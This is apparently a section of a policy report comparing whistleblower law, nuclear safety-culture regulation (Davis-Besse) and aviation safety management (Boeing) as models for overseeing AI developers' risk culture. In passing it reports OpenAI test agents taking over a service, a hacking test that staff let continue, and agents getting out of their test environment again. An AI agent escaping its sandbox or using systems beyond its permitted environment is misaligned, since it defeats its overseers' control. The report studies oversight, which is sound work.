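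Compliance was lowest, at 14.8% (equivalent to four countries out of 27), on protection for "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their job. This should worry AI developers' risk staff in particular. Part of the job of Gannet's risk officer is to tell the risk committee when a model's safeguards don't work. If the chief executive dismisses the officer for such a warning, a court in most member states might treat the warning as ordinary work and not as a report. An engineer who came across the same problem and used the whistleblowing channel could have better protection than the person responsible for finding it. Until national laws improve, a risk officer who expects trouble would be wise to submit important warnings through the whistleblowing channel as well, even though that would be awkward.

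According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven*, some countries also deny protection to people who did not first report to the institution where the wrongdoing happened, although the directive makes that step optional. An evaluator in one of these countries who went straight to the AI Office could lose in a national court despite having followed the directive.

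A law that scores well can still fail in practice. Transparency International, the anti-corruption group, found in 2026 that many national laws copy the directive's rule on the burden of proof but do not place that burden on the employer. Penalties range from €15, which would not deter a company of any size, to €1 million. Courts and authorities rarely impose them, and those imposed tend to be low. Few formally recognised reports go through the system.

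Researchers on the VoiceGuard project interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 lawyers, judges, psychologists and other professionals in six countries. Interviewees said that internal channels were often "compliance theatre" and that retaliation usually took subtler forms than dismissal, such as isolation at work or damage to reputation. In Luxembourg, 60% of respondents felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. Nowers takes this as evidence that the directive can work where the local culture supports it. That is plausible, but with so few interviews, the Luxembourg figure may depend on a handful of people. People who had a bad experience may also have been more willing to take part.

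All three studies come from groups that work with whistleblowers or depend on interviews with them, so they probably give more weight to failures than a neutral survey would. None examined AI companies. Still, the Commission's review found similar weaknesses, and the studies agree closely on where the problems are.

The Commission was due to report on the directive's effects by December 2025. Almost a year later it was still working on the evaluation, and national experts met in Brussels on 27 November 2026 to discuss a supporting study's preliminary findings, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije). Campaigners disagree about whether to reopen the directive. In *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, Transparency International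 urges governments to enforce the existing rules instead, and others fear that a Commission keen to cut red tape would weaken them. But many of the people consulted for *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, a report by the EESC, an EU advisory body, thought the directive's scope was too narrow.

Better enforcement of the directive would solve more problems for developers' staff than amending it would. Without any amendment, governments can protect reports that staff make as part of their jobs, provide interim relief and raise penalties. They can also protect warnings about grave dangers even when no rule has been broken, as Ireland does, but only an amendment would extend that protection to staff in every member state at once.

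## Safety culture regulation in nuclear power

Whistleblower law matters most once a company has stopped listening to its staff. Nuclear regulators have spent about forty years trying to get companies to listen, and they have much more experience of this than anyone in AI. Some of that experience is discouraging. The most serious problem at an American reactor since 1979 developed at a plant where the regulator had inspectors on site.

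### Where the idea came from

The term "safety culture" dates from the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), concluded that even well-reviewed procedures were not enough without a safety culture. American investigators had reached a similar conclusion after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, blaming management more than hardware, as Morrow, Koves and Barnes recount in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014).

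People soon used the term widely without agreeing on its meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), often called INSAG-4. A safety culture is the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". This is stronger than the "balanced" approach in Measure 8.3 of the Code, because a plant manager who delays a restart over what proves to be a false alarm has still acted well by the nuclear definition.

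Attitudes are invisible, so INSAG-4 describes the visible practices that should go with them. Managers define each person's responsibilities without gaps or overlaps. Large organisations have an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management. There are enough experienced staff to work without undue haste, and bonuses do not depend on output alone. Competent people can advance their careers through the key posts, whereas HBOS's risk directors could not expect to advance by staying in risk. Managers treat errors as lessons but discipline gross negligence, a distinction that aviation's reporting rules develop further.

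The group expected every company to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

### What is binding and what regulators only expect

| Instrument | Who has to act | Status | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Nuclear Safety Directive | Operators and national regulators, through national law | Binding | Corrective action, or suspension or loss of the licence |
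| IAEA requirements on leadership and management | Governments, regulators and operators | Binding mainly where national law adopts them | Depends on national law |
| US policy statement on safety culture | Everyone the US regulator licenses, and their suppliers | An expectation | No direct penalty |
| US employee protection rule | Licence holders, applicants and their contractors | Binding | Fines, or suspension or loss of the licence |

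The EU's *Directive 2009/71* (2009), usually called the Nuclear Safety Directive, covers civilian nuclear installations that need a licence. The EU (2014) strengthened it after the Fukushima accident, and member states had until August 2017 to put the changes into national law. The licence holder has prime responsibility for safety, which it cannot delegate, and is also responsible for contractors whose work might affect safety. It must maintain enough money and qualified staff to meet its obligations. Measure 8.2 contains a similar commitment for AI developers, but a nuclear operator that fails to meet the requirement can lose its licence.

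Article 8b requires both the operator and the regulator to take measures to promote an effective safety culture. These include management systems that let staff at every level question whether safety practices work, records of safety-significant experience, training, and reports to the regulator of events that could affect safety. The directive doesn't define an effective culture or explain how to recognise one. A regulator could therefore enforce the duty to report events much more easily than the duty to promote an effective culture.

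The IAEA's requirements on leadership and management, published in 2016 as GSR Part 2, go further on measurement. Senior managers must regularly commission assessments of leadership and safety culture in their own organisation, including independent ones. A draft IAEA guide (2025) covers the requirements in order, starting with responsibility for safety. The IAEA cannot fine an operator or close a plant. Its requirements are binding on its own operations and on projects it assists, but elsewhere they have legal force only where national authorities adopt them.

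The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on persuasion to shape safety culture as a whole. In its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), the NRC says it expects companies to maintain a positive safety culture, defined as a collective commitment to emphasise safety over competing goals. The statement lists nine traits of such a culture, including leaders' decisions, a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns. The NRC states that it cannot enforce the policy, that it did not write the traits for inspections, and that it "will not monitor or trend values". It does monitor companies' performance, since poor performance can signal a cultural problem. The NRC considered a binding rule but thought a policy statement would engage companies better.

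The NRC is much stricter about retaliation. *Employee protection* (2011), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids employers to punish a worker for reporting possible violations to the NRC or the employer, or for refusing to do something unlawful after pointing out the problem. A worker has 180 days to complain to the US Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. The NRC can separately fine the company or revoke its licence. Employment contracts and settlements may not discourage workers from reporting. A parallel rule for newer types of licence, in the Code as of July 2026, provides for similar sanctions.

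This rule covers people who raise a concern only inside the company, while the non-retaliation indicator in Measure 8.3 does not. If Gannet ran a reactor and dismissed its risk officer for reporting a suspected violation to the chief executive, it could lose its licence. The rule's main limit is that the concern must relate to nuclear law, so a worker who raises a danger that breaks no rule has less protection.

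### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had written safety procedures, a licence and resident inspectors. Yet its cooling water, which contained boric acid that can eat through carbon steel, leaked for years through a cracked nozzle in the head, or lid, of the reactor vessel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the acid made a hole of about 130 to 190 square centimetres through nearly 17 centimetres of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, did so. Workers found the hole by chance on 5 March 2002 while repairing the nozzle.

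For several years, boric acid had fouled the air coolers inside the reactor building and rust had clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. Staff repeatedly cleaned the coolers and replaced the filters. When the plant stopped for refuelling in 2000, they found rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head, removed some of them and restarted the reactor with the rest still in place. Nobody with enough authority asked where the acid and rust were coming from. OpenAI's staff later acted similarly when they repaired the service that the company's agents had taken over and let the tests resume.

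Production pressure made it harder to raise the question. A proper inspection needed larger openings in the structure around the head, which engineers had proposed in 1990, but managers kept postponing the work. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later concluded that management had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator.

The regulator also missed several chances to catch the corrosion. In 1993 the industry judged that serious corrosion of this kind was unlikely because staff would notice a leak first, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. In 2000 a resident inspector at the plant had access to a photograph of the rust and boric acid, reproduced in *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse well run, so its staff had less reason to look closely.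 Howell (2002), in *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*, reported for an NRC task force that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

The last chance came in late 2001, after inspectors had found dangerous cracks at similar plants. The NRC had the power to stop the reactor at Davis-Besse, and its staff drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the NRC shelved the order and agreed to a shutdown on 16 February, six weeks after the date its staff had proposed. The NRC's own inspector general later found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy money had largely driven the decision, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman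 disputed this.

### What changed afterwards

Once the hole was public, the licence gave the NRC strong leverage over FirstEnergy. The company needed the agency's approval to restart, as the NRC (2002) reminded it by letter, and the plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced the vessel head and most of the plant's senior managers. The NRC fined it $5.45 million in 2005, and a year later the company agreed to pay $28 million over false statements staff had made to the regulator. The shutdown cost roughly $600 million, about 18 times the two penalties combined.

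Senior NRC managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. The agency also changed its routine oversight to make inspectors more likely to detect a weak safety culture, and these changes have been in effect since 2006, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*.

They work roughly as follows. Suppose an inspector finds that a worker did maintenance without an approved work order. If the inspector thinks the main cause was poor control of work in general, the finding gets a label for that cause. In the version of the system that Morrow and colleagues describe, four findings with the same label within twelve months formed a theme. The NRC raised a formal issue only if it also doubted that the company was dealing with the theme properly. A plant's overall results then determined how closely the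 NRC watched it, on a five-step scale whose last step was unacceptable performance.

The method has the advantage of starting from things that have happened, but a plant with few findings will also have few labels. Davis-Besse looked like such a plant until March 2002.

### Whether surveys can measure culture

The best test of safety culture surveys in the nuclear industry comes from Morrow and colleagues, two of whom worked for the NRC and one for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body. In the summer of 2010 the institute invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to take an online survey. About 48% responded, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of those operating in the United States. The researchers reduced the survey's 110 statements to 60, on topics such as whether safety took priority over production goals, and averaged each site's responses.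 They compared these averages with the sites' performance in the same year and the next.

A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and −1 means one always falls in exact proportion as the other rises. If good culture goes with fewer problems, the correlations should be negative.

| Problem at the plant | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
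| Staff concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings with a culture-related label | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

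The overall culture score correlated significantly with six of the 11 performance measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 tests, so the pattern is very probably real. The significant correlations were modest, ranging from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture scores accounted for between 7% and about 20% of the differences between plants. If a regulator used the survey to pick out the half of plants with the worst culture, about 62% of them would also be in the worse half for unplanned shutdowns, compared with 50% if the regulator picked at random. This estimate uses a correlation of −0.37 and assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

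The survey cannot show that culture caused the results. Staff may rate their managers lower after three emergency shutdowns, although the 2011 figures make this explanation somewhat less likely. Some of the performance measures also depend on inspectors' opinions, and inspectors may have noticed the same atmosphere as the staff. The survey ran only once, and none of the measures covered serious accidents, which are too rare to study this way. Morrow and colleagues add that nobody has established what score counts as healthy.

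Two findings are useful for AI developers. Statements about personal responsibility got the highest average score, 6.54 out of 7, but barely helped distinguish good plants from bad ones. Most people think they take safety seriously, so a survey should ask mainly about managers, colleagues and what happens to people who raise problems. By contrast, plants where staff saw more of a "questioning attitude" had fewer concerns reported to the NRC in both years. The researchers suggest that people go to the regulator when they lose confidence in the company's process.

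The Code's survey indicator, on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, therefore has some support. But it would be very hard to repeat this study in AI. A correlation of about 0.25 in either direction is statistically significant with 63 sites, whereas with ten developers it would have to reach about 0.63, which is stronger than any in the table. For now, a developer would learn more by comparing its own teams, or the same team over several years, than by comparing its average with a competitor's.

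### Whether regulating culture only produces paperwork

One objection to regulating culture is that companies may respond with policies, posters and training records. Davis-Besse supports this objection, because it had a written programme for controlling boric acid corrosion and staff still didn't clean and inspect the whole vessel head. INSAG-4 itself acknowledges that good practices are not enough if people apply them "mechanically".

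The usual reply is that a regulator can judge culture by what people do. The American labels add little paperwork because inspectors attach them to problems they have already found. A company cannot remove a finding about missed maintenance by publishing a statement of values. The European duties to record experience and report events create documents, but someone can check those against what happened at the plant.

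Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer turned industry critic, made nearly the opposite complaint in *NRC and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2014), where he mocked the NRC for calling good safety cultures "swell" without requiring any company to have one. His criticism of the policy statement is fair, but it overlooks the binding rule on retaliation. It is also unclear what a broader rule would require, since neither the NRC nor its critics have a reliable test for a good culture.

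The sceptic is largely right about documents that describe a culture but largely wrong about records of how people handled a particular problem. The AI Office would learn little from Gannet's culture plan and more from the last ten alerts that engineers closed without finding a cause, or the last five safety jobs that managers postponed. At Davis-Besse, records of that kind showed the clogged filters and managers' repeated delays in cutting the openings.

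Nobody has shown clearly that regulating culture improves it. Morrow and colleagues did not test this, and an earlier literature review for the NRC found that the regulator's role in fostering a strong culture "remains unclear". The evidence is stronger for watching for a weak culture than for trying to create a good one by law.

### What depends on licences and resident inspectors

Much of nuclear practice would work without a licensing system. An AI developer can have an independent safety unit, log every unexplained fault, survey its staff and tie bonuses to safety. But three features of nuclear practice depend on powers that the AI Act does not give the AI Office.

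A nuclear operator has to demonstrate that its plant is safe before running it and reassess safety at least every ten years, whereas an AI developer decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and the Commission has to act if it disagrees. The difference is greatest after an accident. FirstEnergy could not restart its reactor without the NRC's agreement, but OpenAI decided for itself when to resume the training it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act has no rule requiring a developer to keep its tests suspended until the regulator is satisfied.

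The licence also makes retaliation much riskier for a nuclear operator than for an AI developer. The AI Office can treat a retaliatory dismissal as evidence of a poor risk culture, but it cannot close the developer's main business because of it.

The third feature is resident inspectors, who work at the plant and can see equipment, read fault reports and talk to staff without arranging a visit. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that should cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, according to an NRC announcement. It still plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, Morgan Lewis reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. That may be right, and inspectors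 may now have more time for what matters most, but Davis-Besse's good record was one reason nobody examined it more closely.

Placing two resident inspectors at each of ten AI developers would require 20 people, about half of the AI Office's safety unit. The inspectors would also need the skill to recognise a strange test log and the authority to require an explanation. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors, but the NRC still did not shut down the reactor despite a photograph of its rusty vessel head.

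## Safety management and just culture in aviation

Staff at Davis-Besse changed clogged filters for years without tracing the rust to its source. Aviation has detailed rules for this kind of problem, which require companies to collect small warnings, look for causes and make one senior manager responsible for funding the remedy. Companies also may not punish staff for most of the mistakes they report. Boeing had adopted most of these structures by 2022, but experts who examined the company over the following year found that many employees did not understand or trust the structures.

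### The parts of a safety management system

A safety management system is a set of routines for finding hazards and dealing with them before they cause an accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, divides it into four parts: safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

Pilots at Petrel, an invented airline, report that they often have to brake hard at one airport. Under Petrel's safety policy, managers have promised to act on such reports and not to blame the pilots. For risk management, Petrel estimates how likely an aircraft is to run off the runway and how bad that would be, then changes the landing procedure. For safety assurance, it checks its flight data three months later to see whether pilots are braking hard less often. For safety promotion, it trains crews in the new procedure and explains the reason for it.

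EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warns against treating risk management as the whole of a safety management system. Petrel's new procedure would achieve little if crews did not know about it or nobody checked whether it worked.

### The manager who can pay for safety

Every airline under EU rules must appoint an *accountable manager* with the authority to ensure that it can finance its activities and carry them out lawfully. The UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*, which contains a rule the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, makes this person directly accountable for safety. EASA expects a new airline to give its regulator the manager's name and experience and explain how funding will be made available. If the manager is not the chief executive, the regulator should make sure that the manager has enough funding and direct access to the chief executive.

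Measure 8.2 of the Code has no equivalent of aviation's accountable manager. It makes the management bodies oversee resources together, so it can be unclear who is responsible when a request for resources is refused. When OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of chips, outsiders could not tell who had decided how many it would get. An AI developer could name one executive as its accountable manager, with control of both the safety budget and the allocation of chips. This would usually have to be the chief executive, because the heads of research and product compete for the same chips. Those two would still be responsible for the risks they create, much as an airline's head of flight operations is, and would answer to the accountable manager.

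EU rules are less strict about the *safety manager*, who runs the safety management system. The binding rule for airlines does not mention this post. EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2019/019/R* (2019) includes it as an "acceptable means of compliance", a way of meeting the rule that regulators already accept. An airline with more than 20 full-time staff should have a safety manager and a safety review board, or apply to use an alternative. The presumption in Measure 8.1 works similarly, except that Gannet would not need approval for its alternative. Tern would be well above the 20-staff threshold, which is much lower than the Code's.

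An airline's safety manager may also run one of its departments if the regulator accepts the arrangement. The Code's presumption rules this out for larger companies. Aviation relies more on a separate *compliance monitoring manager*, who should have direct access to the accountable manager, may not head an operational area, and must use auditors who do not audit their own work. The UK CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* makes direct access to the accountable manager mandatory for safety and compliance staff at companies that manage aircraft maintenance. Aviation rules are therefore clearer than the Code about money and access to top management, but less strict about the safety manager's other jobs.

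Aircraft designers are a closer match for AI developers than airlines are. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/201* (2022) extended full safety management duties to designers from March 2023. A designer that had not corrected its shortcomings by 7 March 2025 would lose its approval or face limits on it. Under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, an independent function must verify that a design meets the requirements before the company declares that it does. Under the acceptable means of compliance, the company should also specify who has the authority to make decisions about risk, which the Code's Measure 8.1 leaves open.

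### Reporting under Regulation 376/2014

Safety management works only if staff report what goes wrong. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, covers any event that endangers people or an aircraft, or could do so if not corrected, so it includes near misses.

Pilots, designers, mechanics, air traffic controllers and ground staff must report certain events that may pose a significant risk, such as near collisions and structural defects. The Commission lists the kinds of events they must report. Companies must also have a system for reporting other hazards voluntarily.

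A person who learns of a listed event has 72 hours to report it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the regulator. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send its preliminary results and planned remedies within 30 days of the person's report. The final results are due within three months in most cases.

These deadlines would have been useful at OpenAI. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June 2026 would have had to file a report by 30 June, and OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator by 3 July, five days before the agents got out again. But staff who thought the agents' activity was acceptable might not have reported it. A list of reportable events would help, because an engineer can recognise "an agent used a system outside its test environment" without judging how dangerous that is.

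The regulation also requires each company to appoint someone to handle reports independently. Other staff may see the names in a report only if an investigation makes it absolutely necessary, and national databases contain no names. Companies and authorities may use the information only to maintain or improve safety, not to assign blame or liability. Companies must regularly tell staff what they have learned and changed, since people have little reason to keep filing reports if nothing seems to come of them.

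The AI Office could not easily copy aviation's rule on blame, because it both receives incident reports and enforces the AI Act. To do so, it would have to promise not to base a fine on what a company had reported. A separate body could collect reports of near misses, while the AI Office continued to receive reports of serious incidents.

### An honest mistake and gross negligence

The regulation defines *just culture* as one in which front-line staff are not punished for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but the organisation does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This protection covers the reporter and anyone mentioned in the report.

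Suppose a mechanic at Petrel fits a fuel seal from the wrong box at the end of a night shift. She realises her mistake the next afternoon and reports it, and Petrel replaces the seal before the aircraft flies. Petrel may not dismiss or demote her because of what she reported. It can probably still retrain her, since the regulation is not meant to prevent action that improves safety. When the safety staff investigate, they find that the two boxes have nearly identical labels and that two other mechanics almost made the same mistake. Had Petrel dismissed her, those two would probably have kept quiet and the labels would have stayed the same.

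Another mechanic sees fuel dripping from an engine an hour before departure, and a colleague tells him that a seal has failed. To avoid a delay, he wipes the fuel away and releases the aircraft without checking. The engine catches fire after take-off. The regulation no longer protects him, because he disregarded an obvious risk, profoundly failed in his professional duty and seriously compromised safety. Petrel can discipline him and use the report against him, even if he wrote it himself.

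It is harder to judge a mechanic who skips a second inspection that everyone on the shift has skipped for months to keep flights on time. She broke the procedure deliberately, so Petrel could call this wilful misconduct, which the regulation does not define. But punishing her alone would leave the habit in place. A fairer test would be whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same. If so, Petrel should look first at the managers who accepted the shortcut.

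Each company must write its own rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. Employees can complain to a national body if their employer breaks the rules that protect them, and member states set the penalties. National criminal law still applies, so the regulation does not guarantee that a pilot or mechanic will avoid criminal investigation.

### How this differs from protecting whistleblowers

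| | Regulation 376/2014 | Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Typical report | A person's own mistake, or a hazard at work | A breach of EU law, usually by someone else |
| Duty to report | Yes, for listed events | No |
| Protection | Against punishment for the mistake and for reporting it | Against retaliation for reporting |
| Main limit | Wilful misconduct and gross negligence | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and within scope |
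| Proof | No special rule | The employer must justify its treatment of the person |
| Going public | Not covered | Protected under certain conditions |

An engineer at Gannet who accidentally gives a test agent access to the internet and reports it at once would get little help from the directive. Her mistake may not have breached EU law, and Gannet could say that it dismissed her for the mistake and not for the report. An evaluator who accuses the head of product of hiding a test result has made no mistake himself, but he needs a way to report without going through his managers and a court that will presume retaliation. A developer's staff therefore need protection both when they report their own mistakes and when they accuse others of wrongdoing.

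Regulation 376/2014 also protects reports that people make as part of their job, which many national whistleblower laws do not clearly protect. Measure 8.3 of the Code contains no just culture rule, and its indicator on retaliation does not cover purely internal reports, even though mistakes are usually best reported to a colleague who can fix them quickly.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

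Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight control software reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, relying partly on Boeing's own employees.

US law lets the FAA delegate some of its work to manufacturers. At Boeing, more than 1,000 employees approve designs, witness tests or inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. When they do this work they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing pays them and decides on their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, which a US House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Gannet's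 evaluators are in a similar position, because the AI Office depends heavily on tests by the developer's own employees.

Boeing had been slow to adopt safety management. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected the benefits of a formal system to be "small", and in a 2015 legal settlement it promised to introduce one. After the crashes it moved much faster, creating a board committee on safety, a confidential reporting channel and a chief aerospace safety officer. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Congress ordered an outside review of how well such measures worked.

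### What the expert panel did and found

The panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA and worked from March 2023 to February 2024. According to its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, members read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* notes that the review was already under way when a plug covering an unused exit came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024.

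The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The table sets some of the findings beside the closest parts of the Code.

| In the Code | What Boeing had | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee on safety since 2019, which also advises on executive pay | Product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022 |
| Processes for managing risk | A safety management system that the FAA accepted in 2020 | Many employees did not know its purpose; no detailed procedure for deciding which business decisions affect safety |
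| Support and monitoring | A chief aerospace safety officer since 2021, and safety training for all staff | Boeing counted who had completed the training but did not measure what they had learned |
| Reporting channels | A confidential channel called Speak Up since 2019 | Staff doubted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently record the concerns |
| Independence of those who assess risk | A separate unit for the FAA's delegates since 2021 | Some engineers still reported to their former supervisors |

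The separate unit reduced the opportunities to interfere with the FAA's delegates. But retaliation remained possible through salaries and the ranking used to decide whom to furlough. Some delegates said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them different assignments they hadn't requested. Managers who decided on pay and discipline could also end up investigating safety reports from their own teams. The panel recommended a more independent investigation process, prompt feedback to people who report, and a record of every concern that staff raise informally.

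The FAA contributed to the problem. Its staff described cases in which FAA managers agreed with Boeing to overrule both the delegates and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them. A delegate who risks their career by refusing an approval has little reason to do so again if the regulator sides with the company. The AI Office could do similar damage if it settled a dispute with Gannet's chief executive without hearing from Gannet's risk officer.

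The panel did not examine a second manufacturer for comparison, and confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report, so readers cannot check much of the evidence. Interviewees may have been guarded, since some said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But that would more likely have made their answers more favorable to Boeing, and union surveys were consistent with the interviews.

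### What Boeing and its regulators have done since

Within weeks of the panel's report, Boeing changed its bonuses so that safety and quality counted for 60% in its commercial aircraft division. In April 2024 the FAA made safety management systems, which had been voluntary for Boeing, compulsory for large aircraft manufacturers and gave them up to three years to comply. That September the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. It announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it was tracking each one.

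In June 2025 the US accident investigation board blamed the loss of the exit panel on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Workers had removed the panel during a repair without making the required record, and nobody noticed that its four bolts were missing.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, less than half an hour of its 2024 revenue, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX that the delegate thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The incident took place while the panel was at work, four years after the crashes and two years after Boeing had separated the delegates from its business units.

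The same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA had withdrawn this power for the 737 MAX in 2019. It evidently thought Boeing's production had improved, but good production figures would not show whether delegates still fear for their careers. Repeating the panel's interviews would test that much better.

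### Whether the Code's indicators would have caught it

Boeing would probably have met most of the conditions for the Code's presumption on paper. Its safety officer reports to the chief engineer, who leads all of the company's engineers, but the conditions do not specify whom the monitoring executive must report to.

Boeing would also have looked healthy on several of the seven indicators in Measure 8.3. Its leaders talked about safety constantly, safety was the "top priority" in its policy until August 2023, and it trained all its staff every year. The indicator on retaliation covers people who publish information or give it to the authorities, so it would have missed most of what the delegates described. It arguably doesn't cover a delegate who is given duller work after refusing to approve a part.

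Three indicators could have revealed these problems. Anonymous surveys would have shown that staff did not know which reporting channel to use, and comparing Boeing's sites would have shown that delegates away from the main factories felt less supported. Records from the reporting channels would have shown how many people never learned what happened to their report. A review of incentives would have revealed the 4% and the supervisors' influence over delegates' pay.

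But a company chooses how to measure these indicators, and Boeing tended to measure what was easy to count. When the panel asked for figures on whether its protections for the delegates' judgement were working, Boeing provided none. The AI Office could avoid relying on such counts by following a few concerns from the first conversation about them until they are fixed.

The AI Office could also interview a developer's staff. Conducting 250 one-hour interviews with two interviewers in each would take about 13 weeks of one person's working time, plus a good deal more for preparation and analysis. Even a small safety unit could run a shorter version at one developer a year, though it would probably need the company's consent, because the AI Office's main powers concern documents and models.
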